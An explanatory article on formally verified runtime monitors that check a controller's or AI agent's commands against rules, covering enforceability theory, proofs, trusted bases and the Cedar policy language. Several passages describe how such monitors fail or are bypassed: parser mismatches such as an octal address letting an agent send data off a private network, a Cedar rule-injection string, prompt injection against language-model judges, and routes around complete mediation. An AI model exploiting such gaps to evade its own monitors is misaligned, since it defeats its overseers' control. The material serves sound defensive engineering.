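# Verified runtime monitors: checking every command against formal rules before it is executed

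## How a monitor checks one command

A verified runtime monitor is a small program that sits between a controller and an actuator, the device or interface that carries out the controller's commands. The controller may be a conventional program, a neural network or an agent that runs on a large language model, and its commands may be motor speeds, payments or file writes. The monitor checks every command against a set of formal rules before the command takes effect, and a machine-checked proof shows that it does so correctly. It then lets the command pass or replaces it with something safer.

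Proving anything substantial about the software that steers a car through traffic is very hard. A monitor is a smaller program that only compares commands with rules, and the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) gives this as the reason a monitor is often easier to verify than the system it watches. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built such a monitor to check the outputs of an autonomous driving agent on a highway. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built one for AI agents that run commands on a computer.

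### A warehouse robot with two rules

Consider a robot that carries bins around a warehouse. Its controller, which nobody has verified, sends one kind of command, set_speed(v), with v in metres per second. The monitor holds a ruleset of two rules:

- Rule 1: when a person is nearer than 2 m, v is at most 0.25 m/s.
- Rule 2: otherwise, v is at most 1.5 m/s.

The robot is invented, but the rules resemble real ones. OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety agency, cited 250 mm/s as the recommended top speed while an operator teaches a robot its movements. The 2012 US standard for industrial robots includes a mode called "speed and separation monitoring". According to ISHN's summary, a robot in this mode slows down as an operator approaches and stops before contact.

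The monitor runs this loop:

```
every 0.2 seconds:
    raw     = receive()                   # from the untrusted controller; may be empty
    cmd     = parse(raw)                  # set_speed(v), or invalid
    d       = read_distance()             # metres to the nearest person, or unknown
    verdict = evaluate(ruleset, cmd, d)   # allow only if a rule permits cmd
    if verdict = allow: out = cmd
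    else:               out = set_speed(0)    # the fallback
    actuate(out)
    log(raw, d, verdict, out)
```

Suppose the nearest person stands 3.4 m away and the controller sends set_speed(1.2). The monitor receives the message as raw text and parses it into a typed command, here the name set_speed and one number. It reads the distance. Rule 1 does not apply, since 3.4 is not below 2. Rule 2 does apply, and 1.2 is below 1.5, so the verdict is allow and the motor gets set_speed(1.2). A few seconds later a worker has walked to within 1.6 m and the controller asks for 0.9. Now rule 1 applies, 0.9 exceeds 0.25, and the verdict is refuse. The motor gets set_speed(0). (A gentler monitor could return a third verdict, replace, and send 0.25; what to do after a refusal is a design problem of its own, above all for machines that cannot safely stop.)

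The monitor forwards cmd, the value it checked, and never raw, the text it received. Suppose the controller sends "0.25e1", which is scientific notation for 2.5, but the monitor's parser stops reading at the letter e and the monitor approves 0.25. If the monitor then forwarded the original text, a motor that parsed it correctly would run the wheels at 2.5 m/s, a speed the monitor never checked. Because the monitor forwards the parsed value, the motor gets 0.25, which is not what the controller meant but is the value the monitor approved.

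Besides speeding, the else branch catches a garbled message, a command that no rule mentions, an unknown distance and a controller that has gone silent. Engineers call this convention default deny, because the monitor refuses a command unless some rule permits it. If someone forgets a rule under default deny, the robot stands still and people notice. The opposite convention lets forgotten cases through. In a simplified example that Sistla and colleagues give, a file copy goes ahead because no rule matches it, and their complete policy needs extra rules to cover the remaining cases. That choice is understandable for a coding agent that issues many harmless commands, though it makes safety depend more on the rules' writers having thought of every case.

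When rules depend on past events, the monitor also uses the log to check later commands. *ActGov* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents, runs a tool call if and only if the verdict is "allowed", then adds the call and its verdict to the history used in later checks. The robot's two rules concern only the present moment, so its log is useful only to people who want to know why it stopped.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used a similar robot, a small commercial one with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a laser distance sensor, and ran its untrusted controller inside the same kind of loop. Their check allows a new speed v if v is 0, or if v is between 0 and the maximum V and the distance d to the obstacle is at least εV. Here ε is the longest possible delay between two checks, so εV is the farthest the robot can travel before the next check. With ε at 220 milliseconds, that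 distance is 5.5 cm. They tested a well-behaved controller and a faulty one that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. The check can also be inconclusive, because the machine arithmetic works with ranges of values and a comparison sometimes has no definite answer when two ranges overlap. The loop then uses the fallback, just as it does when the check fails.

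### Reporting a violation and preventing one

A program that checks the robot's log against the two rules every evening will find every violation, including any in which the robot hit someone, but too late to prevent them. Much of the literature on runtime verification calls this kind of program a monitor too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies formal rules offline in this way to recorded agent runs from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. Its central finding is that the usefulness of such checks depends as much on what the recordings contain as on what the rule language can express. A monitor that prevents violations is also limited by the information available to it, and it has to check commands in real time.

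To prevent a forbidden command from running, the monitor must hold each command until it finishes the check. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this process for an AI agent's tool calls as an intercept-evaluate-commit cycle. The monitor suspends the call, works out the state the call would lead to, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

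Even a monitor in the right place can prevent only problems that commands cause. Suppose the robot is rolling at 1.5 m/s and a person steps out from behind a shelf 1 m ahead. Every command followed the rules when the monitor checked it. Because the loop runs on a clock rather than waiting for a command, the monitor will detect the new distance within 0.2 seconds and send the fallback. By then the robot has travelled up to 30 cm and still has to brake. Bohrer and colleagues use separate checks for bad commands and unexpected physical events. Their controller monitor checks each proposed speed and blocks bad ones. Their plant monitor compares successive sensor readings with the physical model behind the proof ("plant" is the control engineer's word for the physical system). When the readings depart from the model, the program leaves the control loop and raises an alarm. Any recovery after that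 is a best effort, with no claimed guarantee.

### What "verified" means

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) defines a proof about software as a mechanised, logically sound deductive argument that establishes one or more properties of a formal model of the system. "Mechanised" means that a program, the proof checker, accepts the argument only if each step follows by the rules of logic. People may need months to find the argument, but a computer can check it easily, as *What the Proofs Assume* points out in its discussion of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known proofs of this kind.

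For the robot, write out(m, d) for the speed that reaches the motor when message m arrives and the distance reading is d. The specification is then one line:

for every m and every d: if d < 2 then out(m, d) ≤ 0.25, and if d ≥ 2 then out(m, d) ≤ 1.5.

The proof has two cases. If evaluate returned allow, the output is the parsed command, and the claim follows from the correctness of evaluate, which needs its own proof. If evaluate returned anything else, the output is 0, which is below both limits. An unknown distance also leads to 0. The controller appears in the proof only as the source of m, and m can be anything. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses the same technique for AI agents. It represents the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of the command type. The proof must hold for every such value, so it doesn't depend on the AI's capabilities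 or goals.

Testing gives a weaker guarantee, and how much weaker depends on the program. With speeds from 0 to 3 m/s and distances up to 20 m, both in whole millimetres, there are about 60 million combinations, and a tester could try them all on evaluate. Nobody can do that for parse, because a 32-byte message has 2^256 possible values. Testers sample instead, often by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs. Murray and van Oorschot observe that the assurance from fuzzing depends on the assumption that the program in use will never reach a state it did not visit during the tests. They consider the chance that this assumption holds vanishingly small for any non-trivial program.

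The proof covers only the monitor. The theorem about out(m, d) holds even if the robot's controller asks for 3 m/s all day and never delivers a bin. A monitor also observes only the current execution. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) contrasts this with model checking, which examines every state a system could reach.

Many AI products use another kind of checker, a second language model that reads each proposed command and judges whether it looks acceptable. Such a judge can take into account the purpose behind a command, which a check of two inequalities does not. But its verdicts are probabilistic, and Sistla and colleagues note that it is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that steers the model reading it. They conclude that it cannot give a formal guarantee. It is also slower. *NOMOS* (2026) reimplemented one such verifier and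 measured a 74% increase in mean running time and 347 extra model calls over 250 airline simulations, compared with microseconds and no model calls for a rule-based gate. The paper itself proposes a rule-based gate, and another judge might add less overhead, but one that calls a language model for every decision will still struggle to match microseconds.

### Four things that have to be true

A theorem about out(m, d) can make the warehouse safe only if several other conditions hold. The policy language, in which people write the rules, must be unambiguous, the rules must match what their writers intended, the monitor's code must implement the language correctly, and no command can be able to bypass the monitor. Proof can establish the conditions on the language and the code, but it helps only partly in checking that the rules match their writers' intent. Whether a command can bypass the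 monitor depends on the installation.

Giving the language a single meaning matters when two rules apply at once or when none does. If a third rule allowed 2 m/s in the loading bay, the verdict on a command when a worker is standing there might depend on which rule the monitor read first. A separate body of research covers such gaps and conflicts. Sistla and colleagues have proved in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, that the order of the rules makes no difference in their policy language.

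The robot example's ruleset has a flaw that no proof about the monitor would reveal. Rule 1 says that v is at most 0.25. If the motor accepts negative speeds, as the one in the *VeriPhy* robot does, then v = −3 satisfies rule 1, and the robot may reverse at 3 m/s towards a person one metre behind it. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an account of the seL4 proof, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The rules also don't account for braking, so rule 2 permits 1.5 m/s with a person 2.01 m away even if the robot can't stop in that distance. Under ISO 3691-4:2023, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, a truck's brakes should be able to stop it within the range of its personnel detection, according to ANSI.

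Tools can catch some of this. If an engineer uses a prover to check whether the ruleset ever allows a speed above 1.5 m/s in either direction, the prover will return v = −3 as a counterexample, and the engineer can then add a lower limit. *Tether* similarly lets users state invariants and prove that their policy satisfies them. But someone has to think of the property to check, and the invariant, like the rules, may not express what its author meant.

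A proof can connect the policy language to the running program, in the best cases down to machine code, as Bohrer and colleagues did for their robot. The guarantee still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work but that the proof does not cover. Theirs includes the cores of two proof checkers (about 12,000 lines together), a hand-written proof parser, the arithmetic solver, and the assumption that the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory. For seL4, the trusted base includes about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware. The warehouse robot would add its distance sensor, clock and motor driver. If the sensor reads 3.4 m when a person is 1.6 m away, the monitor will approve an unsafe speed of 1.2 m/s even though the theorem is still true.

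Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a row-hammer attack, in which a program flips bits in memory cells that it never writes to. A successful attack on a verified system would not refute the system's proof, because the proof assumes that only a write to a cell can change it, but the attack would still work. They quote with approval the view that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. This helps only if somebody examines those assumptions, but a dozen assumptions are easier to examine than thousands of lines of code.

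Complete mediation is the condition that no command reaches an actuator without passing the monitor. Moon and Varshney call their version effect exclusivity, and their theorem assumes it, since a proof about a program cannot show that nothing else has access to the motor. Andronick's slides, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, similarly note that downloading the verified seL4 kernel does not give anyone a verified system, and that the owner still has to design and initialise the rest correctly. Somebody therefore has to inspect the warehouse robot for other routes to the motor, such as a joystick port for maintenance staff or a diagnostic program that writes straight to the motor bus. The inspection can only establish that no such route exists at the time, since a technician could add one by plugging in a laptop the following week.

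## 1972 to 2013: which rules a monitor can enforce

Complete mediation began as a requirement for shared computers. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine at the same time, since running a separate computer for each level of secrecy was expensive. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported what a panel of specialists thought this would take. The panel was concerned about a hostile user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program on the machine that held everyone else's secrets. Tiger teams, groups of programmers who attacked existing systems to test them, had succeeded in every known attempt. Anderson adds that if a team had found no flaw, the system's security would still have been unknown.

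The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson lays out the list as a matrix, following a paper that Graham and Denning had published the same year. Each user or program has a row, each file or device has a column, and the cells hold operations such as read and write. The mechanism has to meet three demands:

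- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the monitor can grant itself any permission.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and nobody has grounds to certify the system.

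Anderson evaluates a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confines each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitoring. But programs have to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system runs with the memory check suspended, so the machine does not check every memory access. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and successful break-ins had already shown that it protected itself poorly.

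Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed such advice as design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults is an older name for default deny. Least privilege gives each program only the access it needs for its task. How finely a system can apply least privilege depends on what its rules can express. Anderson's matrix can express "this program may send messages", but not rules that depend on the past, such as "this program may send messages until it has read a private file", or on the future, such as "whoever takes a payment delivers the goods".

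### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which of these rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the controller. He treated a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps. The monitor observes each step just before it takes effect and halts the controller if the step would break the rule. It has no other information, so it cannot read the controller's program to predict what comes next, and it does not know what the controller would have done in other circumstances.

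The notation ok(σ) means that the run σ obeys the rule, and τσ means the run τ followed by the steps σ. Three conditions follow from the monitor's position.

1. The monitor judges a single run, so each run must obey or break the rule on its own, whatever other runs are possible. This already excludes rules about information flow. Suppose the robot's route must not reveal what is in the bin. Whether it does depends on which route the robot would have taken with a different bin, and the record of one trip doesn't contain that.

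2. The monitor does not know the future, and the controller may stop at any moment. If it stops after τ, then τ is the whole run. The monitor must therefore prevent τ whenever τ breaks the rule, even if later steps might have put things right. A rule that it can enforce exactly must allow no such repairs: if ok(τ) is false, then ok(τσ) is false for every σ.

3. The monitor has to act at some particular step. So every endless run that breaks the rule must already break it after finitely many steps: if ok(σ) is false, then ok is false for some finite beginning of σ.

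Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in 1977, and it is usually stated informally as "nothing bad ever happens". The speed limit near people is a safety property because the first command above 0.25 m/s breaks it, and no later command can undo that. A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, for example "The robot delivers every bin it picks up". Even after a year without a delivery, the robot might still deliver the bin, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

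Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, because the violation then happens at a definite moment, but that alone does not make it enforceable. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and he notes that it cannot enforce all of them, giving deadlines as his main example.

Two monitors run in series enforce both of their rules, so engineers can split a large ruleset into smaller ones and check each separately. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one. Monitors that claim to prevent information leaks depend on this. They enforce a safety property that rules out leaks, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a private file, so they also block messages that would have leaked nothing. A monitor that immediately halts every run enforces every safety property but allows no useful work.

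### A security automaton for the gripper

Schneider describes such rules with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, including one or more starting states; a set of input symbols, which here are commands; and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the controller. If the current state has a transition for an incoming command, the monitor lets the command through and the automaton moves to the next state. Otherwise, the monitor stops the command.

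Suppose the warehouse robot carries its load in a gripper, and the rule is "no release of the load until the gripper is lowered". To draw the automaton, put two circles on a page, label them *up* and *down*, and mark *up* as the starting state. An arrow labelled "lower" leads from *up* to *down*, and an arrow labelled "raise" leads back. Each circle also has a loop for the commands that change nothing. The loop on *down* includes "release". The loop on *up* does not, and no other arrow for "release" leaves *up*. In table form:

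| State | lower | raise | release | any other command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up (start) | go to down | stay | no arrow: refuse | stay |
| down | stay | go to up | stay | stay |

If the controller sends lower, release, raise, release, the monitor allows the first three commands. The third returns the automaton to *up*, so the monitor refuses the fourth. One bit of memory holds everything the monitor needs from the robot's history to enforce this rule, but other rules need more. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires the monitor to store a number that can grow without limit. He expects the rules of real systems to need only modest storage.

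Connecting the automaton to the machine is harder than drawing it. As drawn, the automaton goes to *down* when the controller sends "lower". If the gripper then jams halfway, the automaton is in *down* while the load hangs a metre above the floor, and the monitor will approve the release. It would be better to move to *down* only when a sensor reports that the gripper has reached the bottom. The rule must also cover every command that releases the load. If the gripper holds its load by suction, for example, switching off the pump also drops it. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the writer of a rule against sending messages has to find them all.

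The automaton also works only if it receives every relevant command and the controller cannot change the automaton's state. Schneider assumes both conditions, which are Anderson's first two demands. The automaton can be part of the program it monitors. In two prototypes, one for Intel machine code and one for Java, Erlingsson and Schneider wrote the automaton's checks into the program before each relevant instruction. This saves time, but the tool that inserts the checks must then be trustworthy.

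### Monitors that drop and add commands

The warehouse robot's monitor replaces a bad command with its fallback and lets the controller continue, which is less drastic than halting it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, presents a theory of such monitors that treats them as editors of the command stream. A truncation automaton can only cut off the stream, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop single commands, and an insertion automaton can add its own. An edit automaton can do all three.

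Once a monitor may change the stream, one has to say which changes are acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues use two principles:

- Soundness: everything that comes out of the monitor obeys the rule.
- Transparency: if the controller's commands already obey the rule, the monitor preserves their meaning.

Soundness is of little use without transparency, because a monitor that blocks every command is sound but keeps the robot from ever moving.

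How much a monitor can enforce depends on how strictly one reads "preserves their meaning". On the strict reading, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, the monitor must let each command of a run that obeys the rules through before it processes the next one. On the looser reading, called effective enforcement, the output only has to be equivalent to the input, and the designer decides which sequences count as equivalent. For instance, closing a file twice may count as equivalent to closing it once.

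Suppose an accounting program moves money by sending two commands, a debit to one account and a credit to another, and the rule is that no debit may remain without its credit. The run "debit" breaks this rule if the program stops there, but the run "debit, credit" obeys it. Because a later command can repair an earlier fault, the rule is not a safety property. A lockstep monitor must allow or block the debit when it arrives, and neither choice is safe. If it allows the debit and the program crashes before sending the credit, the rule is broken and the monitor is unsound. If it blocks the debit, it interferes with a program that may have been about to send the credit, so it is not transparent.

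Dropping or inserting commands does not help here, because any change to the stream at this point spoils the run that would have turned out well. Ligatti and colleagues prove in general that lockstep monitors that can drop or insert commands enforce exactly the safety properties, provided that the controller may attempt any sequence of commands. This condition matters because the monitor can safely let a debit through if somebody has already analysed the accounting program and shown that a credit follows every debit.

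On the looser reading, an edit automaton can solve the problem without any such analysis by holding back the debit. The monitor suppresses the debit and stores it. If the matching credit follows, the monitor inserts the debit and then lets the credit pass. If the program crashes first, the bank receives nothing. The output satisfies the rule in both cases, and a run that already satisfied the rule reaches the bank complete and in the same order, though the debit arrives later. The monitor has therefore enforced a rule that no truncation automaton could.

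Ligatti and colleagues also illustrate insertion with a San Francisco cable car. A passenger who boards must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, either before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown one, the monitor inserts the action "show ticket to driver". The passenger can still show the ticket afterwards, because showing it twice counts as equivalent to showing it once. The example assumes that the monitor can produce a ticket, but Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the report that a monitor may be unable to insert an action that needs a password or secret key it doesn't have.

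Holding a command back has stricter limits, because it works only if nothing depends on the command in the meantime. If the monitor holds the debit until the accounting program sends the credit, but the program waits for the bank to confirm the debit before sending the credit, both wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues therefore recommend the lockstep definition for interactive programs, where an action must return a value before the program can continue. Many language-model agents work this way, reading the result of one tool call before choosing the next.

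Holding back commands causes worse problems when the commands are physical. Suppose a rule says that a robot which enters a narrow aisle must also leave it, and the monitor holds back "enter" until it receives "leave". The controller will not send "leave" until its sensors show that the robot is in the aisle, so the robot stays outside forever. Now suppose the monitor holds back a steering command for two seconds while it waits for a later one. The controller computed the command for the robot's earlier position, and at 1.5 m/s the robot has since moved 3 m, so the turn may take it into a shelf. The definition of effective enforcement compares finished sequences and does not account for when each command took effect. That is often reasonable for bank entries, but braking now is not equivalent to braking in two seconds. A monitor for a moving machine must therefore decide on each command as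 it arrives. This is the lockstep case, in which a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

### What a monitor can only observe

Deadlines are safety properties, but Schneider had found that a monitor could not enforce them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues (conference version 2012, journal version 2013), turned his remark into a general theory. It divides the events in a run into controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, and events that the monitor can only observe. Logins and motor commands are controllable. The standard example of an event that the monitor can only observe is the tick of a clock. Others are a component failure and a decision by an administrator elsewhere to give someone a new role. For the robot, one could add a power cut that opens the gripper.

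Two of their rules look alike, but a monitor can enforce only the first. That rule forbids logins for at least 3 time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can observe the failure, count ticks and refuse logins until it has counted enough. The second rule requires a delivery within 3 time units after every request. The monitor can observe the request and count ticks in the same way, but if no delivery comes, it has no action to refuse.

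Their theorem gives the exact boundary. A monitor that can only allow commands or halt the controller can enforce a rule if and only if these three conditions hold:

- Every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, and that beginning does not end with an event the monitor can only observe.
- A computer can always decide whether a finite run is the beginning of some run that obeys the rule.
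- The empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, obeys the rule.

The first condition adds one requirement to the old definition of a safety property. A violation must still be recognisable and irreparable, but it must now become so at an event that the monitor could have stopped. The second condition, which was missing from Schneider's account, excludes rules that are clearly stated but that no program can check. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* also notes that soundness and transparency were already implicit in Schneider's work, and it builds them into its definition of enforcement.

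### The brake within half a second

For example, a monitor might check the rule "when a person comes within 2 m, the brake is applied within 0.5 s" using a clock that ticks every 0.1 s. The monitor observes a person within 2 m, but the controller does not send the brake command. After the fifth tick the rule still holds, because the controller can still send the command in time. At the sixth tick the rule is permanently broken.

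The monitor could not have prevented this violation by refusing an action. It cannot refuse the sixth tick. Refusing every speed command after the person appeared would not have applied the brake. Halting the controller after the third tick would have made matters worse, because a halted controller never brakes. The rule fails the theorem's first condition because the violation happens at a tick, and the run could still have been repaired just before that tick.

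The problem is easy to find in a drawing of the automaton. The brake rule needs one state for "nobody near" and a row of states that count the ticks since the person appeared. The last state in the row has an arrow for "brake" but none for "tick". A missing arrow normally tells the monitor to refuse, but this one is for an event that it cannot refuse. Basin and colleagues show that a program can perform such a check on any rule written as a finite automaton, and also on rules in a logic with time limits, so an author can learn before installation whether a rule is enforceable. The check can be expensive. For finite automata it is PSPACE-complete, which means that the known methods may take exponentially long in the worst case, and for the timed logic it is harder still. For pushdown automata, which have an unbounded stack as memory, no program can answer the question in every case. (In 2026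 theorists returned to the question of what is enforceable, this time for AI agents that use tools.)

Schneider noticed that such a rule becomes enforceable if it counts the controller's steps instead of seconds. For the robot, the rule would be that after a person appears, the controller may send at most four commands before it brakes. This is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing the fifth command unless it is the brake. But a controller that crashes when the person appears sends no commands, so it obeys the new rule while the robot keeps moving. The rule became enforceable by dropping the time limit, but the person's safety depends on how soon the robot brakes.

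The result does not rule out a machine that brakes within half a second, because it covers only monitors that can only allow or halt. The warehouse robot's loop can also send its fallback without waiting for a command, so it does part of the controller's job. Its success therefore depends on whether it runs on time and whether the motor obeys, and a proof that the loop refuses bad commands covers neither. Ligatti and colleagues similarly warn that a monitor in a real-time system may be unable to finish its computation in the time available.

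### Writing rules that a monitor can enforce

A rule should therefore state which commands the monitor must refuse, given the present command and the record of what has already happened. Many duties can be written this way. "Log every payment" is a requirement about the future if the log entry comes after the payment. Requiring the entry first changes the rule to "refuse a payment unless its log entry already exists", which the monitor can check immediately. The gripper rule has the same form because it allows one command only after another.

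When the required action has to come second, the monitor can sometimes block everything else until it happens. In Schneider's example, once a seller has taken a customer's money, the automaton refuses every action except providing the service. For the robot, the rule might be "refuse to pick up a new bin while another is on board". The controller then has to deliver the bin it is carrying before it can pick up another. But both the seller and the robot can still stop working altogether, and Schneider says that his automaton does not guarantee the service.

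Rules that tell a monitor to insert commands are harder to write. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) argues that anyone who writes a rule directly as an edit automaton must work out both what should hold and how the monitor should bring it about, including every point at which it drops or adds something. He prefers to state the rule as a formula and generate the monitor automatically. For a class of safety properties, he gives a method that does this using only suppression and proves that the resulting monitors are sound and transparent. This approach suits prohibitions because the monitor can always enforce them by blocking the forbidden command.

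Some actions, such as braking, must happen by a certain time even if the controller does nothing. They need a component that can perform them, like the backup controllers that engineers have attached to monitors since the late 1990s. Sometimes a much simpler device is enough. For example, a motor driver can stop the wheels whenever 0.2 s pass without a new speed command. When a person comes near, the monitor then only has to block every speed above zero. The last approved speed expires, and the motor driver begins to stop the robot within 0.2 s. The same thing happens if the controller crashes. Because the motor driver must now meet the deadline, its timer and the brakes become part of the trusted base and need testing.

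## From 1996: proving that a rule language has one meaning and no gaps

A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule has a single meaning. Suppose a warehouse manager writes "permit full speed unless a person is near and the lights are on". A programmer can group the words in two ways, and the two readings disagree in two of the four possible cases:

| Person near | Lights on | unless (near and lit) | (unless near) and lit |
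|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | permit | refuse |
| no | yes | permit | permit |
| yes | no | permit | refuse |
| yes | yes | refuse | refuse |

The manager almost certainly meant the right-hand column. Under the other reading, the robot may drive at full speed towards a person in the dark.

"Unambiguous" can refer to three properties. A policy language has a unique parse if every text in it has only one grammatical structure. It is order-independent if the order in which the monitor reads the rules never changes its verdict. A ruleset is free of conflict if there is always a command that satisfies all its rules. The designer of a language can guarantee a unique parse and order independence once for every ruleset written in it. Conflicts depend on the particular rules, so rule writers have to check for them after every change.

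### One parse for each text

Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open source in 2023, uses braces to avoid the manager's problem. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a grammar in which each rule starts with "permit" or "forbid", names who does what to which object, and ends with optional conditions, each in its own braces after "when" or "unless". The manager therefore has to write either `unless { near && lit }` or `when { lit } unless { near }`. According to Cedar's documentation, a rule applies only if all its "when" conditions are true and all its "unless" conditions are false.

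No program can determine, for every context-free grammar, whether the grammar is ambiguous. Context-free grammars are the usual kind for programming languages. David Cantor, Robert Floyd, and Noam Chomsky with Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved this limit in the early 1960s. The proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post had shown to be undecidable in 1946. Given numbered pairs of strings, say pair 1 = (a, ab) and pair 2 = (ba, a), the puzzle is to decide whether some sequence of numbers produces the same string from the left members as from the right ones. Here the sequence 1, 2 works, since a + ba and ab + a are both "aba".

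Any such puzzle can be turned into a grammar whose sentences are joined strings followed by the numbers of the pairs used, in reverse order. One half of the grammar joins the left members of the pairs, and the other half joins the right members. Within one half, the numbers at the end of a sentence determine how the grammar produced it, so a sentence can have two structures only if both halves produce it, as with "aba21". The grammar is therefore ambiguous exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a program that could tell whether any grammar is ambiguous could also tell whether any of Post's puzzles has a solution.

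Designers get around this result by using a restricted grammar. In an LL(1) grammar, a parser that reads from left to right can always choose the next grammar rule by looking at the next symbol. Since it never has more than one choice, no text can have two structures. A program can quickly check whether a grammar is LL(1), mostly by listing the symbols each alternative can begin with and making sure the lists don't overlap. The restriction also excludes some unambiguous grammars, but the designer of a new language can usually meet it by adding a keyword or a pair of braces.

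A unique parse may still differ from what the author had in mind. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in writing Cedar rules, gives this condition:

```
if resource.owner == principal then true else false &&
resource.isRestricted == false
```

The rule is meant to let owners access only unrestricted objects. But in Cedar's grammar, everything after "else" belongs to the else branch, so the restriction is checked only for non-owners, who are denied anyway. Owners can therefore access restricted objects. Parentheses around the first line fix the rule, but the grammar doesn't require them.

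Programs that assemble rules from pieces of text are also vulnerable to injection. Cedar's security guide shows a program that inserts a user's name into a permit rule. If an attacker supplies `principal,action,resource); //` instead of a name, the rule ends early and the rest becomes a comment. The resulting text has only one parse, but it permits everyone to do everything. The guide recommends templates, which accept values only in fixed slots.

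### When monitor and actuator read the same bytes differently

Two programs can read the same text differently if they implement different grammars, even if each grammar is unambiguous. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cedar's developers compared their production code with their formal model and found that only the production code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses. A program that ignores the leading zero reads 010.0.0.1 as 10.0.0.1, an address on a private network. A program that reads 010 as octal gets 8.0.0.1, a public address. If a monitor ignores the zero and the network software doesn't, an AI agent that is allowed to contact only the private network can send data outside it.

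Another disagreement was about string length. One implementation counted bytes and another might count characters, and an accented letter can be one visible character, two Unicode code points and three bytes. Cedar's developers eventually dropped the length function because they agreed it would confuse users more than it helped them.

If the warehouse monitor sends its parsed value to the actuator as text, it must write that value in a form that the actuator reads back correctly. Let write be the monitor's printing function and read the actuator's parser. The condition is then:

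for every command c: read(write(c)) = c.

Cedar's developers test a similar round trip on rules. They generate a random rule, print it, parse the result and compare it with the original. They found six bugs this way, including missing parentheses around negations, and two more when the test also ran Cedar's formatter. For a monitor, the test has to use the parser in the actual device. If the manufacturer keeps that parser secret, the only way to test it may be to send the device many commands and measure what it does.

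### Order and conflict

Many firewalls check their rules in order and apply the first one that matches. Each request gets one verdict, but reordering the rules can change that verdict, so an administrator who adds a rule must know all the rules above it.

Cedar's verdict doesn't depend on the order of its rules. Let P be the set of permit rules that apply to a request and F the set of forbid rules that apply. The verdict is Allow if F is empty and P is not, and Deny otherwise. The proof is little more than the observation that reordering the rules or listing one twice changes neither set.

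A ruleset can give a definite verdict in every case and still contain a conflict. *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (Abuserrieh and Alalfi, 2022) describes a building with two rules. One turns on the sprinklers when a detector senses smoke. The other closes the water valve when another detector senses moisture. Each rule is sensible alone, and the two commands go to different devices. But the sprinklers set off the moisture detector, so the second rule cuts off their water during a fire.

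Tools can find many conflicts automatically. HomeGuard, one of the tools in the survey, compares rules in pairs with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. HomeGuard found 663 cases of interference in 146 real smart-home apps. But a tool can't find the sprinkler problem from the two rules alone, because neither states that sprinklers cause moisture. Somebody has to supply that information in a model of the building, and the analysis will miss any physical connection the model leaves out.

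### What "complete" can mean

Calling a rule language or ruleset complete can mean three different things. A language is total if every well-formed command in every state receives a verdict in bounded time. A ruleset has coverage if its explicit rules decide every case without falling back on the default. People also sometimes call a language complete when it can express every rule they need.

Totality can be proved once for the whole language. Cedar has no general loops, and each step of an evaluation works on a smaller part of the rule, so evaluation always ends. Cutler and colleagues report that running time is usually proportional to the size of the rules, but quadratic in the worst case because of some set operations. Cedar puts no limit on the size of a rule or a request, though. A monitor with a deadline needs such a limit, because otherwise an evaluation could finish after the deadline.

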